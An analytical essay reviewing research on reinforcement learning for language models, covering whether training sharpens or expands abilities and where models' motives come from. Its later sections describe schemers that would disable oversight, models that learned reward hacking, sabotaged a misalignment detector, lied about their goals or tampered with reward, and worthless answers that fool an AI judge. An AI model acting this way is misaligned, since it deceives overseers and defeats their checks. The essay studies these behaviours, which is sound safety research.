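Accuracy more than quadrupled, while the share of problems the model could solve at least once in many attempts fell slightly. The evidence that this share did not rise is stronger than the evidence that it fell. When Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six algorithms, all six versions narrowly beat the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On a harder set, they scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

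Each training step used 128 problems with 8 attempts at each. Over 450 steps, that is about 460,000 attempts, or 230 for each of the 2,000 training problems. So 256 attempts is a fair test of this run, because training rarely produced a success much less likely than 1 in 256. A developer who runs a thousand times as many attempts could find and reinforce much rarer successes.

The trained model solved 42.5% of the training problems at the first attempt, but it would have solved 67.2% if it had reliably done the best of what it could already do. This comparison matters more for the optimal-policy argument, because it shows that training stopped well short even of what pure sharpening could reach. On problems outside the training set, all six algorithms left a gap of more than 40 percentage points. An ideal optimiser is therefore a poor guide to models like these. But accuracy was still rising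 when the run ended, so the experiment doesn't show where it would level off with longer training.

With a small KL penalty, accuracy stayed about the same, but the model solved far fewer problems within 128 attempts than it did without the penalty. This fits the theoretical result that such a penalty doesn't necessarily prevent coverage collapse.

Reinforcement learning had no such ceiling in Go or Atari games, where agents improved far beyond their starting ability. Yue and colleagues suggest the difference arises partly because language models rely on pretraining to find sensible responses. A model that departs from its pretrained habits mostly writes nonsense, which earns no reward, so training pushes it back toward those habits. This matters for Byrnes's argument because he draws on the behaviour of older reinforcement learning agents, most of which had not first learned human habits.

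### ProRL and the count of gains and losses

The best-known evidence for expansion is ProRL (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. It used a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference model, the combination that Huang and colleagues' theory favours. It reports tasks that the trained model solved every time but the starting model never solved, however many samples were drawn.

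*The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with ProRL, tested this with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's model solved 96% of problems at the first attempt, while the starting model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every problem. The starting model caught up completely on nine kinds of puzzle. On three others, including one-dimensional pattern puzzles and a different graph-colouring task, ProRL's model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. So there was still some expansion under a much stricter test, though no finite experiment could establish the claim "never, however many samples".

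The paper also counted individual problems across mathematics, science, logic, factual questions and code. The second version of ProRL's model solved 48 problems that the starting model missed, and missed 175 that the starting model solved. Every other model in the comparison also lost more problems than it gained.

These counts depend on which problems the researchers chose. Before training, the model could already solve 2,563 of the 3,404 problems, three times as many as it failed. After training, it could no longer solve 6.8% of the problems it had solved before, but it could solve 5.7% of those it had failed. For OLMo-2, a 1-billion-parameter model, both figures were about 12%. The two 14-billion-parameter models in the comparison had a higher rate of gains than losses. A harder set of problems might therefore have shown a net gain. The conclusion that gains were few is firmer, since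 none of these models learned to solve more than about one in eight of the problems it had failed.

Chance also affects the counts. Suppose both versions of a model solve some problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts. There is a 23% chance that only the trained version solves it, and the same chance that only the starting version does. Such luck adds equally to gains and losses, so it can't explain a surplus of losses, but it may account for some of the 48 gains.

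*The Invisible Leash* reports some evidence against the "delays" position. In one series of checkpoints, more training brought fewer new abilities. After 30 steps, the model had gained the ability to solve 13 problems in an olympiad set and lost the ability to solve 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61. On two other benchmarks, small net gains appeared partway through training and then disappeared. If this is typical, continuing an ordinary training run won't be enough to turn sharpening into expansion. ProRL's few lasting gains suggest that how a model is trained matters as well as how long.

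The training method also matters. The same paper compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions, using the same base model and training problems for both. On a benchmark called Minerva, the reinforcement-learning version scored 41% with one attempt, against 36% for the fine-tuned version. With 256 attempts it scored 55%, against 67% for the fine-tuned version and 63% for the base model. The network could therefore hold more abilities than reinforcement learning gave it, but it needed a source of solutions other than its own samples to gain them.

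### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Making 1,024 random guesses per problem would give the right answer at least once on about 64% of the problems, so a high score at large k may be partly luck. The starting model benefits more from luck than the trained model because its answers vary more. In *The Invisible Leash*, reinforcement learning made every model's final answers less varied, including those of ProRL's model, even though its choice of individual tokens became more varied.

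To check whether lucky guesses explained the result, Yue and colleagues first removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without writing out any reasoning. The curves still crossed on the remaining 18 of 30 problems. The researchers then read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME problems, the base model had valid solutions to 5 of the 6 that the researchers could judge, and the trained model to 4 of 6. The pattern also held for programming, where a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

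These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the main result. The AIME check is small, though, and guessing matters most on AIME. If only one in a thousand of a base model's answers to a competition problem is right, researchers should read the solution before reporting that the model can solve it.

Yue and colleagues also argued that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text's tokens on average. On two AIME problems, the base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as the more predictable of its own.

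Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is an average that can obscure a few decisive choices. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and at each of ten points the base model would make the right choice only 10% of the time. The solution's perplexity under the base model would be only about 2% higher than if the model were certain of those ten choices, but the model would be ten billion times less likely to make all ten. Low perplexity therefore shows that the trained model's writing is similar to the base model's, but not that the base model would ever have reached the answer.

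### What training changes in a solution

If RLVR only sharpens, the base model might be able to get the same results without further training. Karan and Du (2025) nearly matched RLVR's results on MATH500 this way, using power sampling, which raises the base model's probabilities to a power. If power sampling matched RLVR on every task, the reward would contribute little beyond making the model's most likely answers even more likely.

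*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three pairs of base and trained models. On MATH500, power sampling raised one base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained version scored 84.4%. Across the three pairs, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training. On AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement over always taking the most likely token. It also made long answers worse, raising the share that never reached a final answer from 12% to 22%. The experiments used one setting of the method and a limit of 8,192 tokens, so other settings might do better. Still, the gap on hard problems is what we would expect where the best answer is not the most likely one, because the reward adds information that the base model's confidence doesn't contain.

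To find where that information was, they then let the base model write a solution, but used the trained model's token whenever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the base model alone was right 10.0% of the time and the trained model 19.3%. With the substitutions, the base model was right 18.4% of the time, recovering about 90% of the gain.

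The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its score to 13.2%. This part of the gain looks like pure sharpening, since supplying one word produced it without any training.

Venhoff and colleagues (2025) had argued that base models can already reason and that training mostly teaches them when to use each kind of reasoning. The trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per answer, often just before checking its work, so Zhang and colleagues tried inserting the word into the base model's answers by a fixed rule. Accuracy fell to 4.5%. This is compatible with Venhoff's view, because a fixed rule can insert the word at the wrong time and interrupt good reasoning. But when Zhang and colleagues examined successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, only about 3% of the tokens borrowed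 from the trained model were openings or pauses of this kind. Three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and nobody has yet worked out which of them mattered.

Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as "a few decisions", but the successful answers each contained about 240 borrowed tokens. At each of those points, the base model ranked another token higher, so it would have produced the borrowed one at most half the time. The chance of it producing all 240 unaided is less than one in 10^72. A small share of changed tokens is therefore no evidence of sharpening. The calculation doesn't prove expansion either, because any particular long text is improbable and most of the changes were probably harmless paraphrases.

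With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, against 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be chance, but the lead over the trained model probably isn't. So the trained model had learned choices that help with problems it doesn't solve when it writes the whole answer itself. Comparing a trained model with its starting model by pass@k can understate what the training added.

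A model can write 96% of its tokens just as the base model would and still reach quite different conclusions. This weakens one reassurance that people might take from sharpening, that a lightly trained model is still mostly an imitator of human text. In this experiment the different conclusions were correct answers, and nothing suggests that the changes affected what the model was aiming for. But a change of aim could alter just as few tokens.

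### Combining simple skills

A model may also gain a new ability by getting better at the individual steps it requires. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, tested this with invented forms of algebra. In one of them, each state is three letters, and the model combines two states by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The model was trained only on problems with a single operation and tested on chains of two to five.

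Wang and colleagues selected the test problems that a model had failed 128 times out of 128 before training. After training on single operations only, models solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight. Their average success rate on the problems in that 22.6% was about 60%. The success rate on a chain of operations closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps.

Sharpening each step can look like expansion when only the whole chain is measured, as with the earlier 50-step agent. If training raises the success rate on each step from 30% to 70%, the success rate on a five-step chain rises from 0.24% to 17%.

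However, 128 failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.24% success rate on a problem has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. By the standard that Yue and colleagues used, many of these "new" abilities might count as old ones. The same mechanism could also let a trained model solve much longer chains, which the starting model couldn't solve in any practical number of attempts. But Wang and colleagues didn't test such chains, and a model may handle each step less well inside a long chain than it does alone.

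For the limit arguments, this is the most important of the experiments that favour expansion. The optimal-policy argument seemed to require that training come across a complete success before reinforcing it. Here, training reinforced the parts on problems where success was common, and the models combined the parts themselves. This is another way training could build, piece by piece, a long plan to gain power. But the test problems specified which operations to carry out and in what order, so the experiment doesn't cover choosing the steps, which is a large part of making a plan.

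The training also made some Llama and Gemma models worse at single operations they had already mastered, though this mostly didn't happen with Qwen models. An optimal policy for these problems would have kept every skill, so a model that improves on average but loses some skills is still some way from optimal.

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, describe how a model could also learn to choose steps. Checking an answer is often easier for a model than producing one. If it tries something, checks it, and tries again, longer answers succeed more often, so reinforcement learning favours longer chains of attempts and checks. The model might then keep improving when it gets more time than it had in training. Setlur and Kumar count this as discovery because the chains can become much longer than anything the base model normally writes.

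They agree that RLVR mostly sharpens when answers are short, the set of training problems is narrow and rewards are only 0 or 1. Yue and colleagues' training runs largely meet these conditions, with 2,000 problems, answers of up to 8,192 tokens and pass/fail rewards. In earlier work on mathematics, Setlur and Kumar gave rewards for progress within a solution, and the resulting models solved many problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Training on final answers alone rarely did this. The theorems about process rewards predict the same difference.

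### Help from a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports the largest gains at high k. Its method first sorts problems by how many attempts the current model needs to solve them. It then trains the model on a teacher's worked solutions to twenty problems, ten that the model can barely solve and ten that it can't solve in 256 attempts. Finally, it applies ordinary reinforcement learning on problems near the edge of the model's ability. The whole cycle runs three times.

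Across five models, this raised the average score at 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed 538 problems in total. The trained versions solved 226 of these and failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. The paper reports that Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems at the first attempt and 23% within 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues got 20% at the first attempt from the version of that model that had only been pretrained. If the curriculum experiment's settings cut answers short or misread them, its training may have raised scores partly by teaching the models to finish in time and use the right format, which is useful but isn't new reasoning.

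Even if the gains are real, they may partly come from the teacher, whose worked solutions brought in reasoning from outside the model, as supervised fine-tuning did in *The Invisible Leash*. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The curriculum experiment therefore supports the claim that developers can expand what a model can do, but gives much less support to the claim that reinforcement learning can do this alone.

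Some of the limit arguments don't require reinforcement learning to work on its own. If a few dozen worked solutions are enough to start training on problems where it would otherwise make no progress, then the exploration barrier is easy to remove wherever a teacher can supply them. The barrier would remain for anything that no available teacher can do, including the superhuman strategies that worry people most.

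### Dependence on the starting model

Reports of surprising successes had made reinforcement learning look even more like sharpening. Some researchers found that training on a single example worked as well as training on a whole dataset. Others found that the rewards didn't need to be very accurate, or that penalising wrong answers was enough. If a model improves when its rewards are partly wrong, it can't be learning much from those rewards.

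*Mirage or Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these claims on several kinds of model and task. Many of the surprising results appeared only when the starting model already had a high pass@k score on the task. On harder tasks, the model learned little from the shortcuts, while standard reinforcement learning with accurate rewards still worked.

The popular combination of Qwen models and school mathematics may therefore be unusually favourable to sharpening. Almost any training that favours a model's better habits helps if the model is already strong, but the content of the reward matters more when it is weak, which is closer to what the limit arguments assume about training. Wu and colleagues show that training still works in the harder cases, but they don't show that it adds abilities beyond the starting model's reach.

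All of these experiments used fairly small open models of at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly tasks with short answers that a program can check. The limit arguments are about much larger systems that act over long periods, so the results carry over only if model size and task length matter little. Length probably matters a lot, because small improvements at each step multiply over a long task, although real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes. Yue and colleagues also thought that agents might go beyond their base models if they could act, see the results and try again.

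The standard test is also hardest to run on long tasks. Giving two versions of a model 1,024 attempts each at a one-hour task would take more than 2,000 hours of running time per problem. The test also requires the version from before reinforcement learning, which companies don't usually release for their leading models. High scores on frontier benchmarks can't replace this comparison, because they don't separate what reinforcement learning added from what a better base model could already do.

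## Where a trained model's goals come from

The experiments so far test what a trained model can do, but the fears in the limit arguments are mostly about what it would try to do. If reinforcement learning only sharpens, a model's motives come from the people and characters it learned to imitate in pretraining, and reward changes how often the model imitates each one. If reinforcement learning also expands, reward could create a motive that no person or fictional character has had.

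A model's goals and abilities can change independently. A model might learn to prove theorems that no mathematician could, but still do so for the same reasons as a conscientious student. Another might acquire a strange new goal without gaining any new skill. Because pass@k measures ability, comparing it before and after training can't show where a model's goals come from.

### Motives that earn the same reward

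In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research try to predict an AI's motives from the way training selects them. They treat an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations inside it that influence its actions. A motive is a pattern that favours actions because of an outcome they are expected to bring about. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to reinforce it.

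Their example is a coding agent. Suppose a motive inside the agent favours writing a particular piece of code. The consequences form a chain:

1. The code passes the tests.
2. The agent gets a reward.
3. The training update makes similar actions more likely, which strengthens the motive behind them.
4. The motive still influences the agent when the developer deploys it.
5. The agent's actions in deployment have long-term effects, such as gaining it money or power.

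A motive could aim at any of these outcomes. Mallen and Shlegeris pick out three families of motive that could all earn as much reward as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something close to it in the chain, such as influence in deployment.
- Schemers want one of the long-term effects, so they do whatever gets them deployed.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrow drives toward earlier steps, such as getting tests to pass or pleasing the user.

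If a flaw in the tests lets the agent hard-code the answers, all three will exploit it. The fitness-seeker does it for the reward, the schemer because training would otherwise replace it with something that scores better, and the kludge because it is motivated to make tests pass. A developer reading the training records would see the same behaviour in all three cases. In deployment, though, a schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue a strategy very different from those it used in training.

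When motives earn the same reward, training that only reweights them leaves their relative shares unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that a kludge drives 10% of the starting model's attempts, a reward-seeking motive 0.1% and a scheming motive 0.001%, and that all three earn the same reward. An honest motive drives the rest, but earns less because it refuses to exploit the flaw. Training multiplies the first three shares by the same factor. Once the honest motive has disappeared, the kludge drives about 99% of attempts, the reward-seeking motive 1% and the scheming motive 0.01%. If the kludge and the reward-seeking motive had swapped starting shares, the model would have become a reward-seeker instead.

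Both outcomes are reward-maximising policies, so the optimal-policy argument could be completely right about a model's behaviour in training and we still wouldn't know the model's goals. The same problem affects any process that selects on behaviour alone, even though a real network doesn't contain a tidy list of motives with fixed shares.

### What breaks the tie

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term "implicit priors" for whatever makes one motive more likely than another when both produce equally good behaviour. If reinforcement learning only sharpens, the most important of these priors is how common each motive was in the base model. If reinforcement learning expands, implicit priors still determine which of these motives the model ends up with, but the base model matters less and other priors more.

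One of these is breadth. Suppose training covers a thousand kinds of task. A drive to hard-code the answers to one kind of test gets reinforced only on that kind, while a general desire to score well gets reinforced on all thousand. Training could therefore favour a fitness-seeker over a kludge that gets just as much reward, and this effect should grow as developers add more varied tasks.

Breadth doesn't favour fitness-seekers over schemers, because both have a single goal that applies everywhere. But a schemer also has to reason that it should seek reward only while this serves its real goal. During training, this extra reasoning always leads it to keep seeking reward, so it never changes the model's behaviour and might gradually disappear. Cohen and Hutter made a similar argument about hidden agents inside an imitator. This argument seems weaker for a language model that reasons in words.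 Such a model works out means to ends on nearly every task, so it keeps using the ability it would need for scheming.

Training may not determine which kind of fitness-seeker a model becomes. One kind wants the reward for the whole episode, which is roughly one attempt at a task. Another wants only the credit that training assigns to its current action. When an episode has a single reward at the end, as is standard for language models, these are the same number and the two kinds behave identically. But taking over the world would need many coordinated actions, which the second kind might find harder, though Mallen doesn't take much comfort from this. A third kind wants to be deployed and will give up reward to achieve it. Developers who remove the first two kinds whenever they notice them could end up with the third, because it has a reason to avoid notice.

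These are pure cases, but Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that much of the danger will come from AIs that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign. Their motives might also change after training. One copy of a model, perhaps while working on an unusually ambitious task, could adopt a long-term goal and pass it to other copies through shared notes or memory. A small prior probability of scheming would then be less reassuring, because the goal might need to arise only once to spread.

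Mallen has since added the larger caveat that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection. Evolution selected people's drives, but culture and deliberation account for a great deal of what they end up wanting. Mallen thinks the same could be true of AIs coherent enough to reflect, and that reflection might even be the main cause of their motives. Pretraining and reward would then determine only where an AI's reflection begins.

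### Changing the text that a model learns from

If motives come from the pretrained repertoire, changing the pretraining text should change the motives. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

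The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two options. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of answers that chose the misaligned option, before any further training:

| Training data | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
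| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned option half the time. So the first model had only a slight preference for good behaviour, and the documents about misaligned AI merely removed it. The drop from 45% to 9% is much stronger evidence. The model can't have simply memorised the right answers, since it did just as well on scenarios that no synthetic document covered.

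Part of this difference survived later training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, the model pretrained with documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the model pretrained with ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout.

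After fine-tuning, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text, which doesn't fit a simple reweighting account. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it. If so, how common a motive is in the base model isn't enough to predict how common it will be after fine-tuning.

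The more serious limitation is that none of the later training was RLVR. The experiment shows that text can set a model's starting motives and that light training leaves them partly intact. Both results are compatible with the dilution argument. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that further reinforcement learning may not leave those motives intact. Documents about aligned AI also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general.

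### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests why documents about AI would change how an AI behaves. It argues that a language model is like an author who can write many characters. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, and David secretly wants the same job, the model has to represent what each of them wants. Later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines are the answers users see. Reinforcing an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

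This explains emergent misalignment well. Models trained to slip insecure code into ordinary programming answers began talking about harming humans. The two behaviours have little in common as skills, but someone who does one is more likely to do the other. Training on the same answers didn't have this effect when the user's prompt asked for insecure code, because writing it on request isn't a sign of malice.

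A more direct sign that models borrow motives from text came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Researchers began its private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the model must have taken the idea from text.

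Marks and colleagues accept that reward can build goal-directed behaviour from nothing, as it did in networks that learned Go and chess without any human games and had no characters to draw on. But a language model's characters already provide flexible machinery for pursuing goals, and later training may adapt this machinery instead of building something new, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Later training may also add little if it mostly draws out what pretraining supplied.

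They expect heavier reinforcement learning to weaken the second of these reasons. They are less sure about the first, which could fail on tasks that no human-like character does, such as running hundreds of factories directly. Their impression is that the persona selection model did not get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, even though developers greatly increased post-training that year. This impression is weak evidence against the dilution argument, and nobody has measured how far the assistant's behaviour has moved from that of any human character.

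Even if every answer comes from a human-like character, the choice of character could serve a goal that no character has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be truthful, but the user would still be misled. A model trained to keep users engaged could likewise switch between characters until it found one the user liked, even though no character wanted to be engaging.

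Pure sharpening could produce this, because it would only have to make each existing character more common in the situations where that character earns reward. *RL creates split personas* suggests that heavy reinforcement learning does this, and points out that training for reward doesn't push a model to be the same character everywhere. Its author says the idea is far from proven. If it is right, a model could approach the highest possible reward using only existing characters, and its overall behaviour would be more like a reward-seeker's than like any one character's. Marks and colleagues think a switching mechanism would probably be crude and might fail in situations unlike its training, which would make it less dangerous than a reward-seeker that plans.

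### Characters beyond the training data

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for today's AI but argues that it will fail for superintelligence, because human text contains no real superintelligence for training to select. A model that became superintelligent would have to extrapolate from the characters it knows to choices involving concepts that no human author has ever had. People who became much more intelligent would also have to extend their values to such choices, but by a different process. The essay predicts that reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics problems will lead Claude to different values from those people would reach. It argues that even a modest difference would be fatal because human values are complex and easy to miss.

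A commenter replied that the model wouldn't suddenly realise it was superintelligent and start guessing how such a being behaves. Alignment and capability training would alternate throughout, and the motives they strengthened would mostly persist. The commenter was more worried about a character that only pretended to be good and would stop pretending once it became powerful. Another commenter noted that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either.

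The essay is right that a repertoire drawn from human text doesn't fully determine what a superintelligence would choose. Its conclusion also depends on two further claims, that the extrapolation would go badly by default and that nobody could correct it along the way. The first reply makes the second claim doubtful, at least while people can still judge the model's behaviour. Once they can't, gradual change is no safer than sudden change. Whether training has sharpened or expanded the model so far hardly matters here, because reaching superintelligence would require expansion.

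### When learning to cheat changes a model

Late in 2025, Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat at programming would affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the experiment. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to manipulate its reward, then trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. When asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then told the user it wanted to help people.

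Most of this looks like selection of an existing character. Passing programming tests doesn't require an ambition to hack Anthropic, but a villain in a story might well both cheat on tests and have that ambition. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed also greatly reduced the other bad behaviour, while strict warnings against cheating made it worse. The same actions earned reward either way, but permission changed what cheating implied about the character who did it.

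The hints also came from documents on which the researchers had fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning, so text had already made the cheating easier to find. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models can learn to hack through reinforcement learning alone without becoming severely misaligned. But *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, reports some wider misalignment outside Anthropic's environments. Whether cheating leads to wider misalignment therefore seems to depend on details of the training, including what the model associates with cheating.

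A later experiment at Anthropic produced a model closer to the reward-seeker described in the limit arguments. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models, using 80 real training environments that they knew were hackable. The trained model took harmful actions to get a high score and was willing to tamper with its own reward. But it appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader or when it couldn't gain by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or interest in reward beyond the current episode.

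The 2025 model resembled a villain, while this one seemed to care about being graded and little else. Training on reward could have created that motive, or it could have brought out a familiar character, since human text is full of students who will do anything for a good mark. Qi and colleagues report that the model they started from never carried out the unauthorised attacks that the trained one did in simulated tests. But a motive that drives one attempt in 100,000 would usually not show up in a few hundred tests, so the change could be either sharpening or expansion. Telling the two apart is harder for motives than for correct answers, because no program can check what a model is trying to do.

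Researchers can test whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that graders reward code style A while OpenAI's leadership prefers style B, and the second copy's documents said the reverse. If the first copy then uses style A in 80% of its programs and the second uses it in 30%, the difference of 50 percentage points measures how much the model favours the grader's preference over the leadership's.

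They applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run aimed only at capabilities. The later versions deferred more to the grader, while their deference to users and OpenAI's leadership changed much less. The latest version's honesty also depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. At least in this run, more reinforcement learning made the model behave more like a reward-seeker.

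This is some of the best evidence for the "delays" position, because it measures a trend in what drives behaviour as well as in how often a model cheats. But the researchers' definition covers both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, so fitness-seekers and schemers still can't be told apart by their behaviour. The trend also doesn't show whether the motive was already in the model's repertoire. A commenter on *RL creates split personas* wasn't sure what the persona selection model would have predicted differently about this behaviour in advance. The complaint is fair, because almost any motive resembles some character if we choose the character afterwards.

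### Whether borrowed motives are safe ones

If training only sharpens, a model's goals will come from human text, but they won't necessarily be safe. Most people in that text aren't trying to take over the world, but it also includes swindlers, resentful employees, slaves who revolt against their masters, and HAL 9000, the computer that murders its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Since the Assistant is an AI, the model may draw disproportionately on fictional machines. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips.

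If an environment rewards cheating, sharpening will favour the characters who cheat. This can happen without the model gaining a new motive, so it is compatible with Turner's account of reward.

The range of motives that training can reach also changes during training. *RL creates split personas* suggests that a model with effectively no chance of committing a serious hack could come to commit one if training first reinforces minor hacks. Suppose the model would commit a serious hack once in ten million attempts, which is too rare to turn up in training. If reinforcing minor hacks raises this to once in a thousand, serious hacks will soon turn up, and training can make them common too. Each stage only sharpens the previous stage's model, but the result is expansion relative to the base model.

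Starting from a good character helps less than one might hope, because a well-behaved model can still make excuses for harmful behaviour. It will hardly ever write that it is about to do something harmful, so training can't easily reinforce that thought. But it might often write that the user would probably want the action, or that the situation is only a simulation. If those thoughts lead to reward, training will make them more common, and the model could behave worse while still seeing itself as good. *RL creates split personas* suggests, with less confidence, that stronger character training would produce more of this self-deception.

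If dangerous motives come from text, as sharpening suggests, they should look like familiar human ones such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers can use the many human examples of these traits to study how a model represents them. Developers can also change the model's repertoire of characters, as Tice and colleagues did. These methods work less well if the problem is how a model switches between characters, because each answer could then look like something a decent person would write.

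## What reward hacking shows about maximisation

Counting exploits is easier than identifying motives, and the rival accounts of training predict different patterns of exploits. If reinforcement learning only sharpens existing behaviour, a model should adopt exploits that it occasionally produced before training. These should take over mainly on problems where honest success is rare, and the hacking rate should level off once they are common. If reinforcement learning expands what the model can do, new kinds of exploit should appear with more training.

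The prediction about where exploits come from matters most, because the other two patterns could also appear if training expands what a model can do. Any good optimiser would cheat more where honest work fails, and no hacking rate can rise past 100%.

### Which exploits training finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether the starting model determines which exploit training finds. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of worthless answer, the researchers calculated its exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per training step at the outset:

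$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

Here N is the number of answers sampled per step, p is how often the model gives the worthless answer before training, and a is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, an exploit that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3, so the first should take hold sooner.

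Only 19 of the unmodified model's 174,760 answers used any of the 14 kinds of exploit, and no exploit took hold within 300 steps of training. So the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers with some exploits mixed in, at rates they chose. An exploit then took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs, meaning that its share of the model's answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The exploit that the judge accepted most often was first in only six.

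This favours sharpening, because a flaw in the judge mattered only if the model was already exploiting it by chance. The exploits that took hold had each earned between 234 and 804 rewards first. Even if the judge accepted every exploit, the unmodified model would earn such a reward about once in 36 steps, which suggests that the delay before it collected 234 could be more than 8,000 steps. The experiment couldn't have revealed a new kind of exploit, though, because it tracked only kinds the researchers already knew about.

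Exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight tries. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If a fraction q of the eight earn reward, each rewarded answer has an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

A lone success therefore gets an advantage of about 2.5, while each of seven successes gets 0.35. An exploit that gets past the judge has a much stronger effect on the model when all the honest attempts fail.

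The starting model was enough to predict which exploit took hold first, but not always which one took hold last. In several runs, an exploit that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first. Once nearly every answer used the first exploit, only an answer with a better chance of acceptance could score above average. In another run, the better exploit had already vanished from the model's answers, so the weaker one stayed. Training first followed the model's existing habits, then moved toward the highest reward if the model still produced the best option. This roughly matches what the theory of coverage collapse predicts.

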